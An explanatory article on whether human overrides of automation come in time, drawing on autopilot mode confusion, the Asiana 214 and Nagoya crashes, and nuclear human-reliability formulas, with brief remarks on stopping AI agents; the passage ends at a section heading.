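# When a human override comes too late: what autopilots and reactor control rooms show about AI agents

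## What automation surprise and human override mean

In a human override, a person stops, opposes or changes what an automated system is doing. A pilot might disconnect an autopilot, for example, or a computer user might halt a program that is partway through deleting files. Designers often count on such actions as the last protection against harm, but in aviation and nuclear power, people have sometimes acted too late, misread the problem or worked against the machine. Both industries have worked for decades on whether anyone can know, before a system goes into use, that a person will be unable to stop it in time. The question has come up again for AI systems that act on computers and in hospitals.

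A supervisor is someone whose job is to watch an automated system and override it when necessary, such as a pilot, a reactor operator, a clinician, or someone running an AI program on a laptop. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) distinguishes this job from two easier ones. Someone in the loop controls the machine directly, like a driver changing gears in city traffic. Someone out of the loop has no control and perhaps no feedback, like the owner of a coffee maker that runs on a timer overnight. A supervisor is "on the loop" and has nothing to do while the automation works, but must step in when it fails.

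### Autopilots, reactor protection systems and AI agents

An airliner's autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach and hold targets the pilots have set, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. It works alongside automatic throttles and a flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route. Pilots enter single targets with the knobs and buttons on the mode control panel and type the route into a separate keyboard unit. Once they activate the route, the aircraft can follow a long sequence of targets with no further input (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*).

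An autopilot's mode is a setting that determines how it responds to a given input. Olson (2001) describes a fatal example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to enter a descent path of about three degrees. In the active mode, the number they entered produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

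The active modes appear as short abbreviations on the flight mode annunciator, part of the main flight display in front of each pilot. The buttons that select the modes are on a separate mode control panel. Modes also change without anyone pressing a button, for instance when the aircraft nears its target altitude or its speed drifts outside safe limits. A pilot who remembers which button she pressed may therefore still be wrong about the active mode.

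A reactor protection system has a narrower task. Sensors measure quantities such as neutron flux, coolant pressure and coolant flow through several independent channels. When enough channels show a value beyond its limit, the system cuts power to the mechanisms that hold the control rods. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, the rods then drop into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Related systems start emergency cooling, because the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. Operators run the plant in normal conditions and can shut the reactor down themselves. After an automatic shutdown, they check that the rods went in, work out what happened and manage the cooling, often for hours.

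A protective action is an automatic or manual action that moves a system towards a safe state, such as shutting down a reactor. A safe state is one in which people can leave the system alone, without further harm, while they find out what went wrong. A reactor with its control rods inserted and its cooling running is close to a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no comparable state, because the crew can't switch it off while they work out the problem.

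An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools or devices. Its tools can include a web browser, a bank account or a hospital's ordering system. A user might ask an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database. A language model produces a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model then produces the next command, and this repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it. Whether a paused agent is in a safe state depends on where in the job it paused. Leaving half the customer records in each database may be worse than never starting the move or finishing it.

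### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Mode confusion happens when the supervisor believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. Automation surprise happens when the system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor expected.

Suppose an airliner is climbing towards 10,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. In climb mode, a new altitude entered by the pilot replaces the old one, and the autopilot flies to it. At 9,500 feet the autopilot switches itself to capture mode to level the aircraft off. Entering a new altitude in this mode cancels the levelling-off and leaves the aircraft climbing with no altitude at which to stop. Just after the switch, a controller asks for 9,000 feet instead. The pilot enters 9,000, believing that climb mode is still active, and turns to the radio. This mistaken belief is mode confusion, and at first nothing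 looks wrong. The automation surprise comes twenty seconds later, when the pilot looks up to find the aircraft passing 10,000 feet and still climbing.

An override comes too late if the time it requires is longer than the time available. Suppose another airliner is crossing at 11,000 feet. The time available runs from the start of the failure, when the climb lost its stopping point, to the last moment an override can still prevent the harm. The time required, including the twenty seconds that pass before the pilot notices anything, is how long it takes to signal the failure, notice it, diagnose it, act, and have the action take effect.

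Researchers sometimes treat mode confusion and automation surprise as the same thing. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, lists them as names for a single class of problem. The distinction matters for timing, because mode confusion is a mistaken belief that can go unnoticed for a long time before the surprise, which is the event that exposes it. A surprise can also occur without mode confusion, such as when a sensor fails, and a pilot who glances at the annunciator in time corrects the mistaken belief without being surprised.

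The invented example is based on a written scenario in which Mauro and colleagues asked 89 airline pilots why the aircraft had kept climbing. About half gave only acceptable explanations, and 42% gave none. In a scenario about an automatic descent that missed its altitude restrictions, only 21% gave consistently acceptable answers. Flight experience made no detectable difference. Some pilots were explaining equipment unlike their own, which probably lowered the scores, but not having to fly an aircraft while they thought may have raised them.

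### Consent, interruption and reversal

People can control an automated system before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. With consent, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. The person can take as long as the situation allows, though waiting can also do harm. With interruption, the system acts on its own and a person can step in, but they have to do so before the consequences they want to prevent. With reversal, a person undoes a completed action, which depends less on speed than on whether the effects can be undone.

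Aviation relies mainly on interruption. Pilots agree to a plan when they enter targets and select modes, but the autopilot does not wait for approval of each control movement. To stop it, they disconnect it or choose another mode. Altitude sometimes makes reversal possible too. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet above the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged without the crew noticing. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet in a steep spiral before they recovered it, and the same lapse at 5,000 feet would have killed everyone on board.

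Nuclear plants also rely on interruption, but in the fastest events the protection system shuts the reactor down without operator approval. Operators generally can't stop such a shutdown once it has begun, by design. They can also shut the reactor down themselves, and in slower events they carry out some protective actions by hand. If a shutdown proves needless, they can restart the reactor, though the plant loses electricity production in the meantime.

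Consent plays a much larger part with AI agents. It usually takes the form of an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. Many agents also have a stop button for interruption, and software that keeps earlier versions of a file allows reversal, though a payment or an email is harder to reverse. Clinical care has long used consent too, with a clinician signing an order before a nurse or a pump carries it out.

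In 1980, Wiener and Curry asked cockpit designers whether an automatic system that is about to change the aircraft's configuration should make the change and inform the crew, or wait until the crew acknowledges it. They left the question open.

### Wiener and Curry, and Bainbridge's ironies

By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate most cockpit tasks, and Wiener and Curry argued that the question had moved from whether engineers could automate a function to whether they should. They credited the ground proximity warning system, an alarm for aircraft flying too close to terrain, with a dramatic drop in crashes into the ground, but they doubted that automation would remove human error.

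Wiener and Curry describe a crash of the Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft. Engineers had fitted it with a device that detects a loss of power and turns the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, partly to keep pilots from shutting down the wrong engine. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left one, the aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died. Wiener and Curry thought much of their analysis would also apply to other large systems, including nuclear power.

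*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) turned worries of this kind into a general argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mostly about industrial process plants, with examples from the cockpit. Her argument begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, many of which are among the hardest in the plant, such as dealing with unforeseen faults. They must monitor the automatic control and take over when it fails, but the automation has removed the practice they need for both.

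Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, without a beginner's swings above and below the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner when the controller fails. That operator will also struggle to tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Something is probably already wrong with the process when the operator takes over, so controlling it takes unusual actions and above-average skill.

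Diagnosis suffers too. People retain knowledge of how a plant behaves by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A supervisor who has to act quickly has no time to do this and must decide with minimal information.

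Experiments had already measured the limits of human attention, but Bainbridge also saw a problem in principle with having a person monitor a computer. Designers install the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more variables into account. The person therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the person should use for accepting them.

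Bainbridge recommended that operators practice, either at the real controls for part of each shift or in a simulator, but cautioned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because people rarely have to step in.

The paper is five pages long and relies on reasoning and a handful of earlier studies. Its reasoning was stronger than the data behind it in 1983. It does not measure how quickly skill fades, which Wiener and Curry had listed among the open questions. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill. They had only reports from training staff, including one manager whose airline had doubled part of its training for copilots coming off a highly automated aircraft.

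Bainbridge also sorted failures by speed, which is the part most relevant to whether a late override is predictable. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Manual shutdown is adequate if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses may gain the operator some time. A failure that develops within a few seconds, as in a pressurized water reactor, needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. This rule doesn't depend on the operator's diligence, so a designer can apply it before anyone operates the plant.

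*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to her own field, which tends to treat human variability as a liability even though few of its standard remedies would work without people's ability to adapt. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay for software practitioners, extends her 1983 paper to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them. This extension is still an analogy and needs to be tested against what agents and their users actually do.

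### Where the term automation surprise came from

The word "surprise" comes from a questionnaire in which Wiener (1989) asked Boeing 757 pilots whether they agreed that "there are still things that happen that surprise me" about the aircraft's automation. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed. Sarter and Woods followed up by asking Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe incidents they had experienced. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied, and 28 of their reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. The response rate was too low to show how common the problem was, but the survey supplied concrete cases, which Sarter and Woods were calling "automation surprises" by 1993. Later studies often cite the handbook chapter *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) for the concept.

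According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The paper also found that crews seldom discover the mismatch from the displays. They usually notice it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then there may be too little time to recover.

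This happened at Bangalore in 1990. According to Sarter and Woods, an A320 pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Making the selection that close to the target also switched the autopilot into a descent mode that held the engines at idle. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Most automation surprises end far less badly. For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year. A second analysis of the same survey, *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), reports that 90% of the incidents led to no undesired aircraft state and that only one incident caused damage. Pilots said they had noticed the problem themselves in 89% of cases and that an alerting system had warned them in 7%. The survey gives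 a fair idea of how common surprises are, but because pilots can report only the ones they noticed and survived, it is a poor guide to how late the worst ones are discovered.

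## How to calculate whether an override can come in time

A designer can estimate whether an override will come too late by comparing the time it requires with the time available. The comparison depends on how long each step takes, not on pilots' memories of past surprises. *Response Timing*, by Haworth, Feary and Mumaw of NASA's Ames Research Center, applies it to a cockpit alert that warns pilots when their aircraft is flying too slowly near the ground. The researchers wrote the paper for a group that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on cockpit equipment. The group was responding to a 2013 crash in which such an alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact.

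### The four delays

Haworth and colleagues divide the time required into four delays and add them up:

Ta = t1 + t2 + t3 + t4

The alerting system takes t1 to generate the alert. This can be less than a second, or many seconds if other alerts are active, and the paper recommends using the worst case. The crew then takes t2 to recognize the alert and complete the recovery procedure correctly. The equipment takes t3 to respond, for instance while the engines speed up and the flaps and landing gear retract. One propulsion expert thought large engines could need more than 30 seconds. Finally, the aircraft takes t4 to go from a slow descent to a climb at a safe speed.

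Adding up the delays overestimates how long an override takes, because most of them overlap. For example, the engines start to speed up as soon as one pilot moves the thrust levers, even if the other pilot still has to raise the flaps. Haworth and colleagues therefore recommend drawing a timeline to find the sequence of steps that determines the total time.

They then compare this total with the time available, which they call the allowable operational time window. If the delays are longer than the window, the crew can't recover reliably, and the late alert has the same effect as no alert. An alert that sounds in every low-speed event can therefore still protect nobody if it sounds too late. A designer can also use the same figures to work out when the alert has to sound, by starting from the latest time by which the aircraft must be flying safely again and subtracting the four delays.

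### How Asiana 214 ran out of time

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. A captain new to the 777 was flying, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. They were making a visual approach and were well above the normal descent path five nautical miles from the runway.

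To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change, a mode in which the autopilot flies to the altitude set on the mode control panel. He had already set 3,000 feet there in case he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb, and the autothrottle pushed the thrust levers forward. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. When a 777 pilot overrides the levers by hand in this mode, the autothrottle changes to hold and stops moving them. The trainee's override stopped the climb but also, without his knowledge, ended automatic speed control.

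James Albright reproduces long extracts from the NTSB's accident report, including the times of these events to within a second.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 84 | Flight level change becomes active and the thrust levers start to move forward |
| 77 | The levers reach idle and the autothrottle changes to hold |
| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at its target speed of 137 knots, with the engines at idle |
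| 27 | Airspeed drops below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing |
| 18 | The aircraft passes 200 feet, where the instructor later recalled seeing about 120 knots |
| 11 | The low-airspeed alert sounds at 124 feet and 114 knots |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 2 | The instructor calls for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away |
| 0 | The aircraft hits the seawall at 106 knots |

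The flight mode annunciator showed the change by displaying the word HOLD, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots remembered seeing it. The trainee had not called out the mode he selected, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. The trainee believed that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed and would take over again once he let go of the levers. When investigators described the same situation to several instructors who trained Asiana's pilots, one wrongly predicted that the autothrottle would keep controlling speed, and another did not know what it would do. A simulator instructor said he had learned only in 2012 that the autothrottle gives no protection against low speed in HOLD mode.

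The crew could also have restored speed control by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switching one back on. On this flight, the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by one of its investigators.

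For the first 42 seconds after the change to hold, the crew had little reason to see the falling airspeed as a problem, because they wanted to slow down. The airspeed reached the target at 500 feet and then kept falling. By then the engines should have been producing much more thrust, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's procedures called for a go-around in those conditions. The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

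The time available, from the loss of speed control to impact, was 77 seconds. The alert sounded after 66 seconds, and the instructor moved the thrust levers about four seconds later, an interval also reported in the Los Angeles Times (2014) account of the NTSB's reconstruction. The engines then had to speed up and the aircraft had to stop descending. Tests showed that a go-around started 11 seconds before impact would probably have kept the aircraft off the ground, but the actual go-around started only 7 seconds before impact and did not. If the engines and aircraft needed the full 11 seconds, the time required was 66 + 4 + 11 = 81 seconds, 4 more than were available.

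The alert left the crew less than four seconds, and possibly no time at all, to recognize the problem, decide what to do and push the levers. The engines' fan speed had risen from about 24% to 92% when the aircraft hit the wall, but the thrust came too late to help.

Most of the 66 seconds passed before airspeed fell far enough to trigger the alert. The alerting system's designers had meant it to prevent stalls in cruise, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). A low airspeed threshold can be adequate in cruise because the aircraft has thousands of feet in which to recover, but it was too low at 124 feet. The NTSB suggested that an alert for the approach might have to account for altitude and engine response time as well as airspeed.

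The crew also had a chance to act without the alert. The instructor recalled noticing the low airspeed at about 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. That was 18 seconds before impact, so he could have waited another seven seconds and still started the go-around in time, but he waited 11. The NTSB included this delay in the probable cause. It cited the automation's complexity as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not described it adequately. The calculation does not depend on who was at fault, which the two companies saw differently. Asiana had criticized the autothrottle's design during the investigation, while Boeing, as AIN (2014) reported, pointed to the pilots' actions and departures from procedure.

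### Why designers should plan for slow crews

The delay t2 is the hardest of the four to determine because crews differ. Haworth and colleagues want designers to measure it with qualified crews in the aircraft being certified. They are wary of standard figures, such as the pilot reaction times assumed in certification tests, because some may date from aircraft that pilots flew mostly by hand. They also want measurements of whole crews, since two pilots working together probably don't take the same time as one.

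The recommended value is the 95th percentile of these measurements, the time within which 95% of crews finish. An alert timed for the average crew would come too late for roughly half of them. One timed for the 95th percentile would still come too late for one crew in 20, so choosing a percentile means deciding what share of late responses to accept.

Planning for slower crews means sounding the alert earlier, at a speed closer to those that pilots fly on normal approaches. A gust of wind is then more likely to set off a false alert. Pilots who hear many false alerts may respond more slowly to a real one, which would lengthen the delay the designer was trying to allow for.

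The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to have a panel of specialists develop requirements for a low-energy alert (one for too little speed, height and thrust in combination) suited to the phase of flight. The resulting proposal, in the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), would require new airliner designs to give a "timely" alert when the aircraft is set up for landing. It tells manufacturers to count every source of delay, including the aircraft's own response. An alert is timely if, "to the extent practicable", a qualified crew can respond to it without exceptional skill, alertness or workload. This wording, used instead of the 95th percentile, gives manufacturers more freedom but doesn't specify how many crews may be too slow.

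If the delays add up to more than the time available, a manufacturer can let the aircraft act by itself. The working group would accept an automatic increase in thrust as part of the solution. The manufacturer can also base the warning on something that happens earlier, such as an unstable approach, in which speed, descent rate or thrust is outside set limits. On Asiana 214, a warning at 500 feet would have come 35 seconds before impact. Allowing 11 seconds for the engines and aircraft to respond, the crew would have had 24 seconds to act, compared with less than four. They might not have used that time, because pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, according to industry statistics cited by the NTSB.

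### Lateness as a probability

The time required varies between crews, so the comparison rarely gives a plain yes or no. Engineers who study nuclear plants have long treated lateness as a probability. In their field, human reliability analysis, they estimate how likely operators are to fail at a task, so that calculations of accident risk can include human failures alongside broken pumps and valves.

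Shalabi, in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, gives a widely used formula for the probability that a crew has not responded in time. With slightly different symbols, it is:

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ)

T is the time left for the human response, m is the median response time, and σ describes how widely response times vary. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

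The formula assumes that response times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The response times therefore have a long tail of slow cases, which is plausible because a crew can be minutes slower than the median but can't respond in less than zero time. To find the share of crews still working when time runs out, an analyst calculates how many standard deviations the logarithm of T lies above the logarithm of m, then looks up how much of the bell curve lies beyond that point.

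To calculate T, Shalabi starts with the total time available and subtracts the time operators need to carry out the action once they have decided on it. The delay before the first sign of trouble and any time the equipment needs to respond must also be subtracted.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A fault will destroy a pump three minutes after it begins. The alarm sounds after 30 seconds, closing a valve takes 20 seconds, and the flow needs another 10 seconds to stop. The operators therefore have 180 − 30 − 20 − 10 = 120 seconds to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and decide to close the valve. Suppose that the median crew takes 40 seconds to do this and that σ is 0.6, which puts about two-thirds of crews between 22 and 73 seconds. Then:

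P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(120/40)/0.6) = 1 − Φ(1.83) ≈ 3%

If the alarm sounds a minute later, T falls to 60 seconds and the probability that the crew is late rises to about 25%. If it sounds two minutes later, T is zero and every crew is late, as they would be with no alarm.

| Time left for the human response (T) | Probability of a late response |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 88% |
| 40 seconds | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 25% |
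| 80 seconds | 12% |
| 107 seconds | 5% |
| 120 seconds | 3% |

The table also shows how much more time a designer needs to allow when following the advice to plan for slow crews. If the designer allows 40 seconds, enough for the median crew, half of all responses will be late. Allowing for the 95th percentile takes 107 seconds, more than two and a half times as long.

### How good the numbers are

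A result such as 3% is only as reliable as m and σ, and few crews have been observed responding to any given rare emergency. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, reviewed the methods nuclear plants then used and found that they relied heavily on expert opinion because data on actual operator performance were "very sparse".

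They also tested whether expert opinion was good enough. Instructors and operators rated how hard it would be to recognize various events and decide what to do about them. The researchers compared these ratings with crews' times in a simulator of the LaSalle nuclear plant. The ratings had little or no relation to the times and were inconsistent with one another. This is a serious problem for any curve that starts from an expert's sense of a task's difficulty.

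Weston and colleagues then dropped the ratings and ran accident drills in the simulator. They grouped similar actions, checked statistically whether the times within each group could be combined, and fitted lognormal curves to them. The ten resulting curves were a clear improvement because they were based on measured times, but all the data came from one plant's simulator. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, so a crew on a quiet night shift may well be slower.

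The spread matters most when the probability of a late response is small. In the pump example, with 120 seconds left to respond, raising σ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases that probability from 3% to 11%, while lowering σ to 0.3 makes a late response almost impossible. The median crew takes 40 seconds in all three cases. Measuring the spread well requires testing many crews, because at a true rate of 3%, a test with 30 crews would produce only one late response on average.

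The formula also treats T as a known number. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sometimes do the same. One NRC example compares a bell curve of estimated times required with a fixed 60 seconds in a confined space. But the time available can be uncertain too, since a leak may be larger or a tank emptier than anyone expects. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) developed guidance for describing both times as probability distributions in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*. If the 120 seconds in the pump example is instead the median of a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.4, independent of how fast the crew works, the probability of being late roughly doubles, to 6%.

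Estimating these distributions still depends partly on asking experts. In *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) describe how they gathered advice on good practice for the NRC's current method of human reliability analysis. At a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in 2022, 35 years after Weston and colleagues had complained about the lack of data, six specialists explained how they estimate time required and time available. Two more replied by email. For the fastest events, many nuclear designers skip the estimate and assume that operators do nothing for a fixed period, often 30 minutes.

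### When the supervisor never notices or gets it wrong

A bigger weakness is that the formula describes only people who eventually respond correctly. As T grows, the probability of being late falls towards zero, which implies that anyone would find the right answer given enough time. But some supervisors never notice the failure, and others settle on a wrong explanation and act on it.

The first problem is that the analyst has to choose a cue, the signal that starts the clock. On Asiana 214, the word HOLD appeared 77 seconds before impact, and as far as anyone knows, none of the three pilots responded to it. The crew did respond to the alert, in four seconds. Weston and colleagues start their clock at a "compelling" cue, which helps only if the designer can tell beforehand which signals people will find compelling.

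The time data also tend to leave out wrong responses. Haworth and colleagues advise against using measurements from crews who acted incorrectly or did nothing. That is reasonable for working out how long a correct response takes, but their 95th percentile therefore applies only to crews who responded correctly. If one crew in ten never does, an alert timed for the 95th percentile of the rest gives enough time to about 86% of all crews. A crew that shuts down its only working engine, as happened on the Nord 262, fails however quickly it acts.

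The NRC deals with this by estimating the two parts separately. Its method combines the probability that operators run out of time with the probability that they fail for other reasons, such as poor information, unfamiliar events or distraction. In simplified form, if q is the probability that the supervisor never notices or misdiagnoses the problem, then:

P(failure) = q + (1 − q) × P(late)

Suppose q is 10% in the pump example. With 120 seconds for the response, the probability of failure rises from 3% to 13%. Doubling the time to 240 seconds lowers it only to about 10%, and more time can't bring it below 10% unless it also makes the operators more likely to notice the fault or correct a wrong diagnosis.

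## How pilots override an autopilot and where the rules stop relying on them

Once a pilot has noticed a fault and decided to act, the remaining delay depends partly on the controls. US rules for airliner autopilots require that an override be quick and not create a new danger. They also limit how close to the ground an autopilot may fly, because below a certain height even a prompt override would come too late.

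The binding regulation is short, and the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), also called Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, describes one acceptable way to comply with it. Manufacturers may propose others. The agency has since amended the circular and lists the active version as *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014).

### The disconnect button and the control column

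Each pilot has an autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel. Pilots should be able to find it without looking and press it with a thumb or finger without changing their grip, even with the other hand on the thrust levers. The autothrottle has its own button on those levers. Manufacturers must assess what would happen if a button failed. If the assessment calls for a second way to disconnect the autopilot, the FAA accepts a switch on the mode panel or the trim switch on the control wheel, but not a circuit breaker.

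On many aircraft, a pilot can also disconnect the autopilot by pushing or pulling hard on the controls. This helps in an emergency such as a collision warning, when a pilot may pull before thinking of the disconnect button. The required force has to be high enough that bumping the control column while getting into the seat does not disconnect the autopilot. On some types, 25 pounds of force is enough outside the approach. Some aircraft require more force during approach and landing, which reduces accidental disconnections but makes the pilot push harder when there is the least time.

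A light and a sound must warn both pilots no matter how the autopilot disconnects, because one of them has to start flying immediately. The sound must differ from every other cockpit warning, and it should continue until a pilot silences it, for instance by pressing the disconnect button again. The rules are looser for the autothrottle, which may stay engaged while a pilot moves the thrust levers by hand if this creates no hazard. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle stayed on after the pilot pulled the levers back, but it no longer controlled the speed.

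A pilot may also push steadily on the controls without disconnecting the autopilot, either because the force is too low or because the autopilot isn't designed to disconnect that way. In the circular, "override" means only this kind of action, against an autopilot that is still engaged. Under the regulation, the autopilot may not create a potential hazard in response. For example, the automatic trim should not work against the pilot and leave the aircraft so unbalanced that it lurches when the autopilot disconnects.

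In flight, test pilots push on the controls with slightly less force than it takes to disconnect the autopilot and watch what the trim does. If force can't disconnect the autopilot, they push against it for an extended period, then press the disconnect button and see how the aircraft reacts.

### How the pilots and the autopilot fought at Nagoya

On April 26, 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan. Seven of the 271 people on board survived. While flying by hand, the first officer accidentally activated the go lever, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996). The lever increased thrust and selected go-around mode, which guides the aircraft into a climb.

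Two surfaces on an airliner's tail raise and lower the nose. The control column moves the elevator, a flap hinged to the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The stabilizer is much larger, and a motor tilts it slowly to trim the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. At Nagoya, the crew was moving the elevator one way while the autopilot moved the stabilizer the other.

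In a letter to the FAA four months later, the NTSB (1994) used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened. The aircraft had levelled off at about 1,030 feet. Nine seconds later the crew engaged both autopilots, which probably went into go-around mode and tried to climb. The crew wanted to land, so they pushed the control column forward. About three seconds after the autopilots engaged, the stabilizer began to tilt nose-up and continued for 18 seconds until it reached its limit. The crew's override seemed to be working, because the aircraft descended towards the normal approach path. The autopilots stayed engaged for another 12 seconds.

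The captain then decided to abandon the landing, and thrust increased. The engines hang below the wings, so more thrust pushes the nose up. With the stabilizer at its limit, even full nose-down elevator could not keep the nose down. It rose to 52 degrees, the airspeed fell to 78 knots, and the aircraft stalled about 1,800 feet above the ground.

The NTSB found no failure in the engines or flight controls. The crew could have pressed the disconnect button at any time in the roughly 33 seconds that the autopilots were engaged. But the button does not return the stabilizer to its earlier position, so the longer the crew waited, the more they had to correct. By the end, they needed to disconnect the autopilots, realize that the aircraft was badly out of trim, and move the stabilizer back before adding much thrust.

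The pilots could not disconnect the autopilots by pushing the column. On this A300, a push of about 33 pounds would disconnect them above 1,500 feet, but no amount of force would do so below that height in landing or go-around mode. The trim switches on the control wheels did not work in those modes either. Trimming by hand made a distinctive sound, but the autopilot moved the stabilizer almost silently. Although the operating manual told pilots not to fight the autopilot, the NTSB thought the accident probably would not have happened if pushing the column had disconnected the autopilot or an alert had warned the crew that the stabilizer was moving.

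There had been a warning in 1991, when the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 tried to override its autopilot on approach to Moscow. The aircraft pitched up and climbed above 1,500 feet, where the autopilot disconnected. But the crew didn't know how far the stabilizer had moved, and the aircraft pitched up steeply twice more before they regained control.

In June 1993, Airbus offered A300-600 operators new software that let pilots disconnect the autopilots by force down to 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines planned to install the software when the computers next needed repair. The stabilizer on flight 140 started moving at about 1,000 feet, where the new software would have let the pilots disconnect the autopilots by pushing hard enough. Japan's investigators criticized the design of the flight control computers, the pilots' actions and the airline's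 training, according to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport*.

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004) proposed new autopilot rules that came out of a US study of cockpit automation. According to the proposal, Nagoya was the main reason for that study. The proposal also describes a 1996 flight on which the captain of an MD-11 feared that the autopilot would descend past 24,000 feet. The captain pulled back on the column and then disconnected the autopilot. The override came early enough, but it made the aircraft pitch up with a force of 2.3 g, which injured four people. The final rule, the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), applies to new designs and to significant changes in existing ones.

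### Testing a failure and a delayed response

The certification test checks whether pilots can recover from an autopilot failure if they respond after a set delay. Pilots test the failures identified in the manufacturer's safety analysis, either in an aircraft or in a simulator.

The test team introduces a fault under the most dangerous combination of weight, speed, flap setting and other conditions. The fault may be a hardover, in which the autopilot drives a control as far as it will go, or a slowover, in which the aircraft gradually drifts off its path. The FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* (1968), an earlier version of the guidance, says that in approach tests the pilot should not know when the fault is coming.

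The team must then identify the recognition point, the moment when a pilot with no outside view would realize they need to act. The pilot may feel the aircraft move, see a deviation on an instrument or hear an alert. Control column movement alone does not count, because the pilot may not be holding or watching the column. For a hardover, the FAA normally assumes that the pilot takes at least one second to recognize the problem. A slowover can take much longer to recognize. On an approach in changing winds, for example, the pilot might recognize it only when the display shows the aircraft one full dot away from the correct descent path.

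After recognition, the pilot deliberately waits before acting. The delay is three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, and one second on approach and during maneuvers such as turns. There is no delay in the final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet.

Finally, the pilot disconnects or overpowers the autopilot and returns to normal flight without a dangerous maneuver. When the team measures the height lost on approach, the pull-up should add no more than about 0.5 g, or half the force of gravity. A harder pull-up would reduce the height lost in the test, but the FAA could not count on an ordinary pilot to pull that hard.

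### The evidence for three seconds and one second

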